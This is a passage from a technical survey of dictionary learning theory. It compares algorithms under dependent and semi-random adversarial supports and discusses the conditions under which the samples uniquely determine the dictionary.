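This test fails on the example pair. A sample that contains one of the two atoms usually contains the other, so three samples with no common atom can appear to share one. The assumption allows the pair only if c is at least 9. If p shrinks while q/p stays at 0.8, no constant c is large enough.

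Even with the samples grouped correctly, estimating an atom as the direction of greatest variance among the samples that contain it can be inaccurate. Among the samples with A_1, 80% also contain A_2. If the inner product of the two atoms is 0.1 and we ignore all other atoms, the direction of greatest variance is about 18 degrees away from A_1.

A second theorem by Arora and colleagues allows a pair to co-occur up to n^ε times as often as it would by chance, puts a looser limit on triples and drops the conditions on signs. But it requires k to be at most about n^(1/4), and the accuracy no longer improves indefinitely with more samples. The first theorem's limit on k, √n/(μ log n), is also restrictive at moderate sizes. For 10,000 random atoms in 1,000 dimensions, it is about 0.8, so the theorem does not cover even one active atom per sample.

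### Nice distributions

Barak and colleagues limit co-occurrence by a conditional probability instead of a multiple of chance. They scale the coefficients so that E[x_i^d] = 1 for an even number d and call the distribution (d, τ)-nice if

- E[x_i^(d/2) x_j^(d/2)] ≤ τ for every pair i ≠ j, and
- the expectation of every product of d coefficients is zero unless the product is a perfect square.

For ±1 coefficients with equal frequencies, the first expectation is q/p, the probability that one atom is active given that the other is. Independent atoms with p = 0.01 have τ = 0.01, while the example pair has τ = 0.8. The condition does not become stricter as atoms become rarer, so with p = 0.0001, τ = 0.01 allows a pair to co-occur 100 times as often as it would by chance.

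The algorithm estimates the d-th moment of ⟨y, u⟩ as a polynomial in u. Expanding the moment gives the sum of ⟨A_i, u⟩^d over all atoms, plus cross terms. The second condition removes every cross term that could be negative. The first condition bounds the remaining cross terms by τ times a number that depends on d and σ, the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. Taking more samples does not reduce them, so Barak and colleagues treat them as permanent noise.

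A high order d makes the atoms easier to distinguish from this noise. If a unit vector u satisfies ⟨A_i, u⟩² ≤ 1 − ε for every atom A_i, the sum of ⟨A_i, u⟩^d is at most σ(1 − ε)^((d−2)/2), whereas it is at least 1 when u is an atom. For σ = 10 and ε = 0.1, which means that u is at least about 18 degrees from every ±A_i, d = 60 brings the sum below 1/2.

The theorem requires a very small τ. The proof bounds the cross terms by τ(σd)^d, and a sharper version of the argument gives about τ(σd)^(d/2). At d = 60 and σ = 10, the sharper bound is τ × 10⁸³, so τ would have to be below 10⁻⁸³. If every sample has at least two active atoms, some atom must be active with probability at least 1/(m − 1) given that another is active, so m would have to exceed 10⁸³. The theorem shows that the allowed τ does not shrink as n grows, but it is of little use for data of any realistic size.

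A sum-of-squares program then finds a pseudo-distribution over directions u with a large d-th moment. This pseudo-distribution may mix all the atoms, so the algorithm has to isolate one. It does this by reweighting the pseudo-distribution by the squared product of about log n random linear functions of u. With inverse polynomial probability, one atom gets far more weight than all the others together. Keeping track of moments of degree log n takes n^O(log n) time, which is quasi-polynomial.

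If τ is at most n^(−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, the algorithm can use samples in place of the random functions. The weight ⟨y, u⟩² from a sample y that contains A_1 is large at A_1 and, on average, at most about τσ elsewhere. Multiplying roughly log m/log(1/τ) such weights isolates A_1. For m = 10,000 and τ = 0.01, this takes two samples. Under this bound on τ, the number of samples multiplied is constant, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time with up to about n^(1−δ) active atoms when m is proportional to n.

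The algorithm of Ma and colleagues runs in polynomial time for a small constant τ, which allows k to be a constant fraction of m. It does not require moments of degree log n, because its random contractions need only a single eigenvalue to stand out. The allowed τ depends only on the accuracy and σ.

None of these results requires incoherence. Two atoms can be nearly parallel because the algorithm may return one vector for both. But the dictionary cannot be very overcomplete, since σ is at least m/n. For example, with n²/2 atoms, σ is at least n/2 and d would have to grow with log n.

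### A faster method for orthogonal atoms

In *Fast and robust tensor decomposition with applications to dictionary learning*, Schramm and Steurer (2017) avoid semidefinite programs when the atoms are orthonormal. They need the nice condition only at d = 4, and they identify which cross terms can exceed the signal. Flattened to an n² × n² matrix, the fourth moment contains three kinds of cross term for each pair of atoms. Summed over all pairs, two of these kinds each have norm at most τ, while the signal has norm 1. The third kind, (A_i ⊗ A_i)(A_j ⊗ A_j)ᵀ, can add up across pairs. With 1,000 atoms and E[x_i²x_j²] = 0.01 for every pair, the sum has norm about 10.

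Rearranging the indices solves the problem:

1. Flatten the tensor with indices 1 and 2 as rows, subtract a small constant ε from every eigenvalue and set negative results to zero. This suppresses the two harmless kinds.
2. Flatten the result again with indices 1 and 3 as rows. The third kind now takes the form of a harmless one.
3. Subtract ε from the eigenvalues again and set negative results to zero.
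4. Limit the singular values of two n³ × n flattenings to 1, then apply random contractions as in Jennrich's algorithm.

For a small enough constant τ, this method recovers 99% of the atoms, and each estimate has squared inner product at least 1 − O(τ) with the true atom. It uses about m³ samples, though Schramm and Steurer suspect m² would be enough. Rescaling extends the method to linearly independent atoms but fails for overcomplete dictionaries, a case they leave open.

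### Subtracting two samples

The second nice condition restricts the signs of the coefficients. Features that are either absent or present with a positive value violate it, since E[x_1x_2] is then positive for any two atoms that ever occur together. Barak and colleagues suggest subtracting one sample from another. The difference y − y′ = A(x − x′) is a sample from the same dictionary, and each of its coefficients is as likely to be positive as negative. However, it has about twice as many active atoms and slightly more noise.

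Taking differences of samples makes all the required expectations zero when the coefficients are independent, but not when their supports are dependent. Let every active coefficient be +1 and let z = x − x′. For the example pair, E[z_1z_2] = 2(q − p²) = 0.0158 and E[z_1²] = 0.0198, so z_1 and z_2 have a correlation of 0.8. Barak and colleagues therefore assume the second condition separately. They note that inverse polynomial violations are tolerable and leave open whether the condition is necessary.

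### Iterative Atom Refinement

The proof for one recent method depends heavily on the supports. In *Iterative Atom Refinement*, Christie, Moscoso and colleagues (2026) start from a random direction, select the N/m samples with the largest inner products with it, average them, scale the average to length one and repeat. They prove that, with high probability for large m, after three rounds all the selected samples contain the same atom. About m log m independent runs find all the atoms.

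The theorem assumes orthonormal atoms, coefficients of 0 or 1, and a data set that contains every support of size k exactly once, with k fixed as m grows. The proof relies on every support being present. Suppose the current direction has a larger inner product with A_1 than with A_2. For every selected sample that contains A_2 but not A_1, the data also contain the sample with A_1 in place of A_2. That sample has an even larger inner product with the current direction, so it is selected too. The selected samples therefore include A_1 at least as often as A_2, and each round preserves the order of the atoms.

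Dependent supports break this pairing. Take orthonormal atoms with 0/1 coefficients, let A_1 and A_2 each appear in 80% of the samples that contain the other, and start the algorithm exactly at A_1. Since A_1 is active in kN/m samples, the first selection consists of samples with A_1, about 80% of which also contain A_2. Their average is close to A_1 + 0.8A_2, apart from small contributions from other atoms. For k ≥ 2, more than N/m samples contain both atoms, and these now have the largest inner products. The next average is close to A_1 + A_2, and the algorithm stays there.

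Christie and colleagues also tested the method outside the conditions of its theorem. It recovered all 300 atoms of random dictionaries with dimensions from 300 down to 30. This is evidence that the method can handle overcomplete dictionaries, but not that it can handle dependent supports.

### What each method assumes

The limits on k leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Dictionary | Supports | Active atoms per sample |
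|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth cumulant with smoothed analysis | Any, after perturbation, up to order n² atoms | Pairwise independent, with random signs | No limit |
| Ribot and colleagues, order 4 | Square and invertible | Any in general position, with random signs and unequal frequencies | No limit |
| Arora and colleagues, first theorem | Incoherent | Groups of ℓ at most a constant factor above chance | About √n/μ, and below √m |
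| Arora and colleagues, second theorem | Incoherent | Pairs up to n^ε times chance, with a limit on triples | About n^(1/4) |
| Barak and colleagues | σ bounded | Conditional probability at most τ = n^(−δ) | About τm |
| Ma and colleagues | σ bounded | Conditional probability at most a small constant τ | About τm |
| Schramm and Steurer | Linearly independent | Conditional probability at most a small constant τ | About τm |
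| Christie and colleagues | Orthonormal | Every support of size k exactly once | Fixed k |

### Perturbing the supports

No published theorem appears to combine a perturbed dictionary with dependent supports. The closest results each handle only one of the two. *Sample Complexity Analysis for Learning Overcomplete Latent Variable Models through Tensor Methods* (2014) allows dependent supports under moment conditions similar to those of Barak and colleagues, but assumes the atoms are uniformly random directions. The smoothed order-4 theorem by Ma and colleagues covers any perturbed dictionary, but cross terms of constant size can exceed the error it tolerates.

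There also appears to be no theorem that covers perturbations of the supports themselves. Anari and colleagues come closest by applying bit flips to assemblies of neurons, but in their problem the goal is to recover the vectors of zeros and ones, and no unknown dictionary mixes them.

Random flips would also do little to reduce dependence. If each atom's presence in each sample flips with probability r, the covariance q − p² shrinks only by the factor (1 − 2r)². With r = 0.01, the cross term of the example pair falls from 0.0079 to 0.0076. The diagonal entry rises to 0.0186, because flips switch on many atoms that were off, and the cross term is still 41% of it. With 10,000 atoms, the average number of active atoms per sample rises from 100 to 198. The semi-random model avoids this increase because only a small fraction of its samples need random supports.

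## Learning a dictionary when an adversary chooses most of the supports

A semi-random model mixes random and adversarial choices in one instance, so that an algorithm cannot succeed just by exploiting regularities found only in fully random inputs. Avrim Blum and Joel Spencer started this line of work in the 1990s, and Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian extended it to finding hidden structures in graphs. In many of these models the adversary is monotone, meaning it may only make changes that seem to help the algorithm.

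### How extra help breaks an algorithm

Suppose a graph has 10,000 vertices, a hidden group of 1,000 are all connected to one another, and a coin flip decides every other edge. Members of the group have about 5,500 neighbours and other vertices have about 5,000, give or take 50, so picking the 1,000 vertices with the most neighbours finds the group. A monotone adversary then deletes 1,000 edges between each member and the outside. This separates the group more clearly from the rest, but its members now have only about 4,500 neighbours while the other vertices still have about 4,900, so the same method picks the wrong vertices.

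Błasiok, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Semirandom Planted Clique and the Restricted Isometry Property*, call simple methods of this kind brittle. They also note that a monotone adversary makes detecting communities in random graphs harder, even for a learner with unlimited computing time.

Sparse recovery shows the same effect. *Semi-Random Sparse Recovery in Nearly-Linear Time* (Kelner, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a measurement matrix in which an unknown subset of the rows has the restricted isometry property and an adversary adds any number of other rows. All the measurements are correct, so the adversary only adds information.

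Suppose x is 1 in positions 1 and 2 and zero elsewhere. The adversary adds many copies of two true equations, x_1 + x_3 = 1 and x_2 + x_3 = 1. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a fast greedy method, starts with the position whose column best matches the measured values. Here it starts with position 3, even though x_3 is zero, because column 3 matches those values exactly on the added rows.

The linear program that minimises the sum of absolute values still finds x, because x satisfies every added equation and these equations can only rule out other candidates. Kelner and colleagues give examples where orthogonal matching pursuit and another popular fast method fail, and design an algorithm that works despite the adversary and runs in time nearly proportional to the size of the matrix.

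### The model

Dictionary learning has no comparable linear program when A is unknown. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan presented a semi-random model for dictionary learning at the theory conference FOCS in 2018. The model produces N samples as follows.

1. For βN of the samples, chance picks the supports. Each atom is active with probability about k/m, and the atoms are nearly independent.
2. An adversary looks at these supports and then chooses the supports of the other (1 − β)N samples, with at most k atoms in each.
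3. In every sample, each active coefficient receives an independent random value from the same symmetric distribution, such as +1 or −1 with equal probability.
4. The model shuffles the samples and gives the learner y = Ax for each, without marking which supports were random.

The random supports may be mildly dependent. Given any small set of active atoms, another atom may be active with probability up to a constant times k/m. The values may have magnitudes anywhere between 1 and some constant C. The dictionary must be μ-incoherent.

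The fraction β can be as small as an inverse polynomial in n and m. With m = 10,000, k = 10 and β = 0.001, the model guarantees that a given atom appears in one sample in a million. The adversary decides whether it appears in any other samples, and with which other atoms.

Without noise, the adversary cannot make the dictionary ambiguous, because any dictionary that explains all the samples must also explain the random ones. Almost all the supports may be adversarial, but every sample is still a sparse combination of the true atoms. This is not so in models with corrupted data, such as a sum-of-squares result that Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan cite, which allows a small fraction of the samples to be completely arbitrary.

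### Why averages over all the samples mislead

An adversary who controls 99.9% of the samples can make the cross terms in the fourth cumulant as large as the signal for many pairs at once, and the random samples contribute only 0.1% of the average.

Other averages have the same weakness. A later algorithm by Arora and three colleagues picks two samples u and u′ and computes the matrix

B = average over y of ⟨y, u⟩⟨y, u′⟩ yyᵀ.

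If u and u′ share only the atom A_1 and all supports are random, the weight ⟨y, u⟩⟨y, u′⟩ is close to ±1 for samples that contain A_1 and usually small for the rest. B is then close to a multiple of A_1A_1ᵀ, from which the algorithm can recover A_1. For other choices of u and u′, B is not close to a rank-one matrix, so the algorithm can discard it.

Now suppose that the adversary always uses two orthogonal atoms A_1 and A_2 together, and that the learner happens to pick two samples that both contain A_1 + A_2. If no other atoms interfere, the weight is 4 for samples in which the two coefficients have the same sign and 0 for samples in which they differ. Only ±(A_1 + A_2) survives, and B is a multiple of

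(A_1 + A_2)(A_1 + A_2)ᵀ.

This matrix has rank one, so the algorithm accepts a direction 45 degrees from both atoms. For three atoms that always occur together, A_1 + A_2 + A_3 is seven times as strong as the other directions in their span, by the same calculation. In general, a group T of co-occurring atoms can produce the false direction Σ_{i∈T} A_i.

Methods that do not use moments do not carry over to this setting either. Grouping samples by shared atoms fails on the example pair from the previous section. Spielman, Wang and Wright's algorithm for square dictionaries relies on the fact that the rows of the coefficient matrix are the sparsest combinations of the rows of the data matrix, which may not hold when an adversary chooses the supports.

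### Testing one direction

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan accept that some candidate directions will be false and test every candidate separately. For coefficients of ±1, the test of a unit vector z has three steps.

1. Compute |⟨z, y⟩| for many samples, adversarial ones included.
2. Accept z if a noticeable fraction of the values lie within η of 1 and almost none lie outside both [0, η] and [1 − η, 1 + η]. Here η is a small tolerance, and the allowed fraction of strays is smaller than the required fraction near 1 by a factor of about km.
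3. If z passes, average all samples with ⟨z, y⟩ ≥ 1/2, scale the average to length one and return it.

A true atom passes because

⟨A_1, y⟩ = x_1 + (the sum of x_j⟨A_1, A_j⟩ over the other active atoms).

The terms of the sum have random signs, and for random atoms the sum has a standard deviation of about √(k/n). For k = 10 and n = 1,000 that is 0.1, so a histogram of |⟨A_1, y⟩| has one peak at 0 and one at 1. The restricted isometry property keeps the sum small for every support the adversary could choose.

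The table compares true and false directions by the share of samples in each part of the histogram. It uses the pair of atoms from the previous section, in which each atom is active in 1% of the samples and both are active in 0.8%. We assume the two atoms are orthogonal and ignore the others.

| Direction z | Near 0 | Near 0.5 | Near 0.71 | Near 1 | Near 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A_1 | 99% | 0 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
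| (A_1 + A_2)/√2 | 99.2% | 0 | 0.4% | 0 | 0.4% |
| (A_1 + A_2)/2 + w/√2 | 99.2% | 0.4% | 0 | 0.4% | 0 |

The direction (A_1 + A_2)/√2 fails because it has peaks at 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and √2 ≈ 1.41 instead of at 1. A sample with only one of the two atoms gives 0.71. A sample with both gives 1.41 if their signs agree and 0 if they differ.

The last row is harder to reject. Here w is a unit vector that is orthogonal to both atoms and not close to any other atom, so z has inner product 1/2 with each of the two. When both atoms are active, |⟨z, y⟩| is 0 or 1, as it would be for a true atom. Only a sample with exactly one of them active gives the value 1/2, which distinguishes z from a true atom.

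If the adversary never separates the pair, samples that do separate it come only from the random portion. With m = 10,000, k = 10 and β = 0.001, they make up about two in a million samples. The test cannot use them in 1,000 dimensions, because with η = 0.4, interference alone would push about 60 in a million samples of a true atom into the gap between 0.4 and 0.6. Any threshold that rejects z would then also reject A_1. In 3,000 dimensions the standard deviation of the interference falls to 0.06, which pushes fewer than one in a billion samples of a true atom into the gap.

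The averaging in step 3 improves an approximate atom no matter which atoms occur together. Among the samples with x_1 = +1, every other active coefficient is as likely to be +1 as −1, so the other atoms cancel out in the average, even one that appears in every sample containing A_1. With enough samples, the average is within any chosen inverse polynomial of A_1.

### Why false directions fail

The hard part of the proof is showing that every direction far from all the atoms fails. For a direction z, let a_i = ⟨z, A_i⟩. For a sample y with support S and random signs, ⟨z, y⟩ is the sum of a_ix_i over i in S.

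Suppose first that every a_i is small. If the sum is never near 1, z fails because there is no peak there. If the sum is near 1 with some probability, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan show that it must also fall well between 0 and 1 with a comparable probability. The central limit theorem is not enough to prove this, because its error may be far larger than the probabilities involved. With a random z, k = 10 and n = 1,000, for example, the value 1 is ten standard deviations from zero. Their proof compares sign patterns instead.

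1. Take any pattern of signs for which the sum is about 1.
2. Flip each sign independently with probability 1/3. On average, the new sum is one third of the old one.
3. Suppose that the squares a_i² over the support add up to at most 1/64. Then the standard deviation of the new sum is below 0.12, and by Chebyshev's inequality the new sum lies between about 1/6 and 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.
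4. The flipped pattern has the same distribution as the original one. A sum between 1/6 and 1/2 is therefore at least half as likely as a sum near 1.

(The written proof sets the flipping probability to 1 − 2b when the target is a fraction b of the original sum. That is correct for b = 1/3. For other targets it should be (1 − b)/2, which repairs the argument.)

If the squares add up to more than 1/64, the sum is close to a normal variable with a standard deviation of at least 1/8, because each term is small. It then falls between 1/6 and 1/2 with constant probability.

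When some a_j is large, flipping signs may not be enough, as in the example of the direction with two inner products of 1/2. By the restricted isometry property, only about 1/γ² atoms can have |a_i| above γ, so at most about 100 have |a_i| above 0.1. The proof uses samples that contain one of these atoms, j, but none of the others. In such a sample, ⟨z, y⟩ is a_jx_j plus a sum of small terms, which has a reasonable chance of landing in the gap. So for any atom and any small set of other atoms, the test needs a few samples that contain the atom and none of the set. The random portion supplies these samples.

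### Finding candidates

The test can reject bad directions but cannot suggest good ones. To generate candidates, the algorithm guesses 2L − 1 samples u^(1), …, u^(2L−1), where L is a constant of at least 8, and averages all the samples with product weights:

v = average over y of ⟨u^(1), y⟩⟨u^(2), y⟩ … ⟨u^(2L−1), y⟩ y.

It does this for every possible choice from a pool of samples, scales each v to length one and tests it.

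Suppose all 15 guessed samples (for L = 8) come from the random portion and contain A_1 with coefficient +1. If y contains A_1 with coefficient x_1 = ±1, each factor in the weight of y is roughly x_1, so the weight is about x_1¹⁵ = x_1. The weighted sample x_1y then contributes +A_1 whatever the sign of x_1. The number of guesses must be odd because with an even number the weight would be about 1 and the contributions x_1A_1 would cancel. If y lacks A_1, a typical factor is about k/√n, or 0.3 for k = 10 and n = 1,000, and the product of 15 such factors is around 10⁻⁸.

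Using many guessed samples lets the method handle a larger number k of active atoms. When all supports are random, three guessed samples are enough only for k up to about n^(1/3).

The adversary can still place other atoms alongside A_1 in the samples being averaged. But the guessed samples are random, so they seldom contain the same other atoms, and the independent signs in y cancel the main contribution of those atoms to v. If the guesses come from the adversary's samples, the result can be A_1 + A_2 or something worse, and the test rejects it. The algorithm needs only one good guess for each atom.

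To prove that a good guess works, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan had to bound sums of products of the guessed samples' coefficients, which are zero most of the time. Standard inequalities don't take advantage of these zeros, so their bounds are too loose. For one term with two guessed samples, they give a bound of about √m, whereas the typical size is about k/√m. With m = 10,000 and k = 10, the bound is 100 and the typical size is 0.1. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan prove a new inequality by first showing that little of the array of weights remains when its indices are restricted to the random supports, then applying a standard bound to what is left. This works if the weights aren't concentrated in a few rows, which incoherence and a bound on the largest singular value of A ensure.

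The adversary also sees the random supports before choosing its own, so the guessed samples are not independent of the data the algorithm averages. To handle this dependence, the proof takes a fine grid of the co-occurrence frequencies the adversary could produce and shows that the algorithm works for all of them at once.

### Uncovering rare atoms

The error in v is small compared with the frequency of the most common atom, not with the frequency of A_1. The averages therefore recover only atoms that are at most log m times rarer than the most common one. An adversary can make an atom a thousand times rarer than the rest by avoiding it.

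The algorithm finds the common atoms first and then reweights the data. Each round has four steps.

1. For every atom found so far, mark the samples that contain it. These are the samples whose inner product with the estimated atom has magnitude at least 1/2.
2. Solve a linear program for sample weights between 0 and 1 such that each found atom has a weighted frequency of at most about k/m.
3. Draw a new data set, choosing samples with probability proportional to their weights.
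4. Generate and test candidates again, using the new data set for the averages.

The linear program always has a solution, because giving weight 1 to the random samples and 0 to the rest meets the constraints. The learner doesn't know which samples are random, and the solver may return quite different weights, but any solution is good enough. Every sample has k active atoms, so the weighted frequencies of all m atoms add up to k. If the learner has found m′ atoms, their frequencies add up to at most about m′k/m. At least one of the other m − m′ atoms must then have a frequency of about k/m or more, which is high enough for the next round to find it. The learner therefore finds every atom in at most m rounds.

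This count assumes exactly k active atoms in every sample, but the model allows the adversary to use fewer. An adversary could add samples with only one atom each. Once the learner has found enough of those atoms, the weights could fall entirely on these samples, and no new atom would appear. For ±1 coefficients, discarding unusually short samples should fix the argument, because the restricted isometry property ties a sample's length to its number of active atoms.

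Step 1 must identify the supports correctly for every pattern of signs. If the choice of samples depended on their signs, the signs in the new data set would no longer be independent, and the other atoms would not cancel in the averages. For ±1 coefficients, Step 1 is guaranteed to meet this requirement when k is at most √n/(8μ), which is again below one for 10,000 random atoms in 1,000 dimensions.

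### How many active atoms the method allows

In the semi-random model, the algorithm recovers every atom to any inverse polynomial accuracy when k is at most √n, up to logarithmic factors and powers of μ and of the overcompleteness. This bound on k does not depend on β, but the number of samples needed grows polynomially in 1/β. Arora and colleagues reach about the same limit on k for supports that are close to random.

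If all the supports are random, the same averages and test work for k up to about n^(2/3), provided that A also has the restricted isometry property. For n = 1,000,000, that raises the limit from about 1,000 active atoms to 10,000, again ignoring logarithms. The adversary lowers the limit in two ways. It can put the same k − 1 atoms alongside A_1 every time, whereas with random supports a given atom joins A_1 in only a fraction k/m of cases. It can also make atoms rare, which forces the algorithm to identify supports exactly, and this is possible only for k up to about √n. With random supports every atom is equally common, so the reweighting is unnecessary.

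The test is valid for much larger k, up to n divided by a power of log m, so finding candidates is the bottleneck. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan posed as an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for k close to n in the semi-random model.

These limits are asymptotic and leave out enormous factors. The theorem divides √n by, among other things, the 32nd power of log(nm). For m close to n, that power alone exceeds √n until n is about 10¹⁸⁸, so the theorem does not cover even one active atom in smaller dimensions. Much of this probably comes from the proof, but the algorithm itself also needs a prohibitive number of samples and amount of computation. For n = 1,000, m = 10,000, k = 10 and β = 0.001, the bound for the test requires about 10²⁴ samples to reach an accuracy of 0.1, ignoring constants. The pool used for guesses would need tens of millions of samples before it could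 be expected to hold 15 random ones that contain a given atom with coefficient +1, and there are about 10¹⁰⁰ ways to choose 15 samples from such a pool. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan report no experiments.

### What the adversary is not allowed to choose

The adversary controls the supports but not the coefficient values, and the method relies on those values throughout. If the adversary could also choose signs, it could always give A_1 and A_2 the same sign, and step 3 of the test would return a blend of the two. Coefficients that are either 0 or 1 cause the same problem, as they did in Iterative Atom Refinement.

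Active coefficients must also stay away from zero, since the test checks for an empty gap in the histogram. If they were spread evenly between −1 and 1, a true atom's histogram would have no gap, and the atom would fail the test. When the magnitudes vary between 1 and C, the proof also requires a noticeable share of them to be close to 1, because large coefficients can leave the gap empty even for a false direction.

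The guarantee for the full algorithm allows only inverse polynomial error in the samples, although the test alone tolerates an adversarial error of length up to about η, which is one over a power of log n, in each sample.

The test also shows why the method needs incoherence. Suppose two atoms, A_1 and A_2, have an inner product of 0.7. Every sample that contains A_2 but not A_1 then puts a value near 0.7 into the histogram for A_1, and the test rejects A_1 even though it is a true atom. If the inner product is close to 1, the test cannot separate the two atoms' samples, and its final average mixes them.

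## Which collections of supports determine the dictionary

In the semi-random model, a few samples with random supports are enough to determine the dictionary. Weaker conditions on the supports also work if running time does not matter. But for some collections of supports, several dictionaries fit the data equally well, even with infinitely many samples.

### Two atoms that always occur together

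Let A_1 and A_2 be orthogonal atoms that are active in exactly the same samples, with independent coefficients of ±1. Apart from the other active atoms, each of these samples contains A_1 + A_2 or A_1 − A_2, up to sign. Now replace the two atoms with

(A_1 + A_2)/√2 and (A_1 − A_2)/√2.

The new dictionary reproduces every sample, using one atom where the old one used two. The new atoms are orthogonal, and their inner products with the other atoms are at most √2 times the old bound. A learner who looks for the sparsest explanation therefore picks the wrong dictionary, and incoherence is no reason to prefer the right one.

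The only remaining clue is that the new atoms have coefficients of ±√2, while all the others have ±1. A learner who knows that every atom has length one and every active coefficient is ±1 can reject the new dictionary. The learner can then recover the true atoms A_1 and A_2 by taking half the sum and half the difference of A_1 + A_2 and A_1 − A_2.

### Every triple of atoms

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan prove that two conditions determine the dictionary when the coefficients are random signs:

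- A has the restricted isometry property with δ equal to one over a power of log m, for some k up to n divided by a power of log m.
- Every triple of atoms occurs together in at least an inverse polynomial fraction of the samples.

Polynomially many samples then determine the atoms, up to order and sign, each to any inverse polynomial accuracy. Earlier results required either nearly random supports or about m^k samples.

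The learner in this theorem applies the column test from the previous section, with one extra check, to every direction in a fine grid on the unit sphere. In 100 dimensions, a grid with spacing 0.1 has about 10⁹⁹ directions, so the theorem shows what the data determine but gives no practical method. The condition on triples also requires many samples. With 10,000 atoms and k = 10, there are 167 billion triples and each sample covers 120 of them, so covering every triple once takes at least 1.4 billion samples.

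The test requires |⟨z, y⟩| to be close to 0 or 1 in almost every sample, and the false directions z that could pass it show why triples matter. Let a_i = ⟨z, A_i⟩, and suppose that ⟨z, y⟩ is close to 1 for a sample that contains atom i. The same sample with the sign of x_i flipped is equally likely, and the flip changes ⟨z, y⟩ by 2|a_i|. Unless |a_i| is close to 0, 1/2 or 1, the new value is not close to 0 or ±1, and z fails. If |a_i| is close to 1, z is close to a true atom. So a false direction can pass only if all its inner products with the atoms are close to 0 or 1/2 in magnitude. By the restricted isometry property, at most four of them can be close to 1/2.

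- If there are two, z is the kind of false direction that the column test alone can accept. The extra check averages the samples with ⟨z, y⟩ close to 1. For a true atom the average has length 1, but here it is A_1 + A_2, up to signs, which has length 1.41. The test rejects any average longer than 1.1.
- If there are three or four, any sample that contains at least three of them gives a value of 3/2 or 2 with probability at least 1/8. The condition on triples guarantees such samples.

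This proof relies on knowing the scale. The condition on triples allows two atoms to always occur together, because the support {1, 2, 3, 4} contains the triple {1, 3, 4} even if atom 1 never appears without atom 2. The extra check on length separates such atoms.

### Four atoms that occur in pairs

Requiring only that every pair of atoms occur together would not be enough. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan show this with four orthogonal unit atoms A_1, …, A_4 and the four vectors

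B_1 = (A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + A_4)/2,
B_2 = (A_1 + A_2 − A_3 − A_4)/2,
B_3 = (A_1 − A_2 − A_3 + A_4)/2,
B_4 = (A_1 − A_2 + A_3 − A_4)/2,

which are also orthogonal and of length one. Suppose that every sample contains exactly two of the four atoms, with random signs, and that all six pairs are equally likely. Each sum or difference of two A atoms is also a sum or difference of two B atoms.

| Pair | First plus second | First minus second |
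|---|---|---|
| A_1, A_2 | B_1 + B_2 | B_3 + B_4 |
| A_1, A_3 | B_1 + B_4 | B_2 + B_3 |
| A_1, A_4 | B_1 + B_3 | B_2 + B_4 |
| A_2, A_3 | B_1 − B_3 | B_2 − B_4 |
| A_2, A_4 | B_1 − B_4 | B_2 − B_3 |
| A_3, A_4 | B_1 − B_2 | B_4 − B_3 |

With both choices of overall sign, the 24 signed pairs of A atoms match the 24 signed pairs of B atoms one to one, so the two dictionaries produce the same distribution of samples. They also have the same number of atoms, sparsity, lengths and coefficient values, so the scale no longer helps to tell them apart. In the column test, B_1 gives only the values 0 and 1, and the average in the extra check is B_1, which has length 1.

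Adding m − 4 other atoms and including a random k − 2 of them in each sample gives an example of any size in which every pair of atoms occurs together. An adversary can also use many such blocks of four. If each sample contains two atoms from each of ten blocks, the learner can swap each block independently, which gives at least 1,024 indistinguishable dictionaries. In general, the number can grow exponentially with k.

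Smoothing the dictionary does not rule out the alternative dictionary B. The identities in the table hold for any four vectors, so after a perturbation the B vectors still reproduce every sample, and only their lengths change slightly. Samples that use a different number of atoms from the block help distinguish the two dictionaries. For example, A_1 alone equals (B_1 + B_2 + B_3 + B_4)/2, which needs four active atoms in B.

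The triples condition is sufficient but not necessary. It fails when k = 1, because no two atoms occur together, but each sample is then a multiple of a single atom, so the samples still determine every atom that appears, up to scaling.

### Atoms that also occur apart

For coefficients whose magnitudes vary, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan replace the triples condition with the one that the column test needed in the semi-random model. For any atom and any set T of other atoms, with the size of T up to a power of log m, a non-negligible share of the samples must contain the atom and none of T. A pair of atoms that always occur together violates this condition, and so does the block of four, because A_1 never appears without one of the other three. Neither this condition nor the triples condition implies the other.

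The absence condition takes far fewer samples to meet. With 10,000 atoms and k = 10, about 15 million samples with random supports guarantee it for every T of up to 100 atoms, compared with more than a billion for the triples.

### Many different values on each support

The block of four relies on the coefficients taking only two values. If the values vary continuously, the same six supports determine the dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011) study this case in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* without assuming random signs or any distribution of supports. They assume only the spark condition, that any 2k atoms are linearly independent, so no sample has two k-sparse representations. Given k + 1 samples with randomly drawn continuous coefficients on each of the C(m, k) possible supports, the data determine the dictionary and all the coefficients with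 probability one. For the four atoms with k = 2, that takes 18 samples.

They also construct a fixed set of coefficient vectors that works for every dictionary that satisfies the spark condition. The set has k·C(m, k) vectors on each support, in general position, meaning that any k of them are linearly independent.

1. Suppose that another dictionary B with m atoms also gives every sample a k-sparse representation. It has only C(m, k) possible supports, so among the k·C(m, k) samples with true support S, at least k must share one support S′ in B.
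2. Those k samples are independent and lie in the span of the atoms in S, so they span it. They also lie in the span of the B atoms in S′, which has dimension at most k, so the two spans are equal.
3. Every support in A is thus matched to a support in B with the same span. A lemma about such matchings shows that the atoms themselves agree, up to order and scale.

With ±1 coefficients, the first two steps of the argument fail. On the support {1, 2}, the samples A_1 + A_2 and A_1 − A_2 are linearly independent, but their supports in B are {1, 2} and {3, 4} respectively. If the coefficients can take more than two values, as in the sample 2A_1 + A_2, the match between pairs fails.

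The argument assumes little, so it is general but requires a very large number of samples. For m = 10,000 and k = 10, the random version requires about 3 × 10³⁴ samples, and the fixed set has about 7.5 × 10⁶⁷ vectors.

### Fewer supports, with noise

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that not all C(m, k) supports are needed to determine the dictionary. They require that each atom appear in the same number r of supports and be the only atom common to those r supports. They call the second requirement the singleton intersection property. If the atoms are arranged in a circle, the m groups of k consecutive atoms satisfy it. For k = √m, 2k supports are enough. With 10,000 atoms in a 100 × 100 grid, the 100 rows and 100 columns can serve as the supports, since each atom is the only one in both its row and its column.

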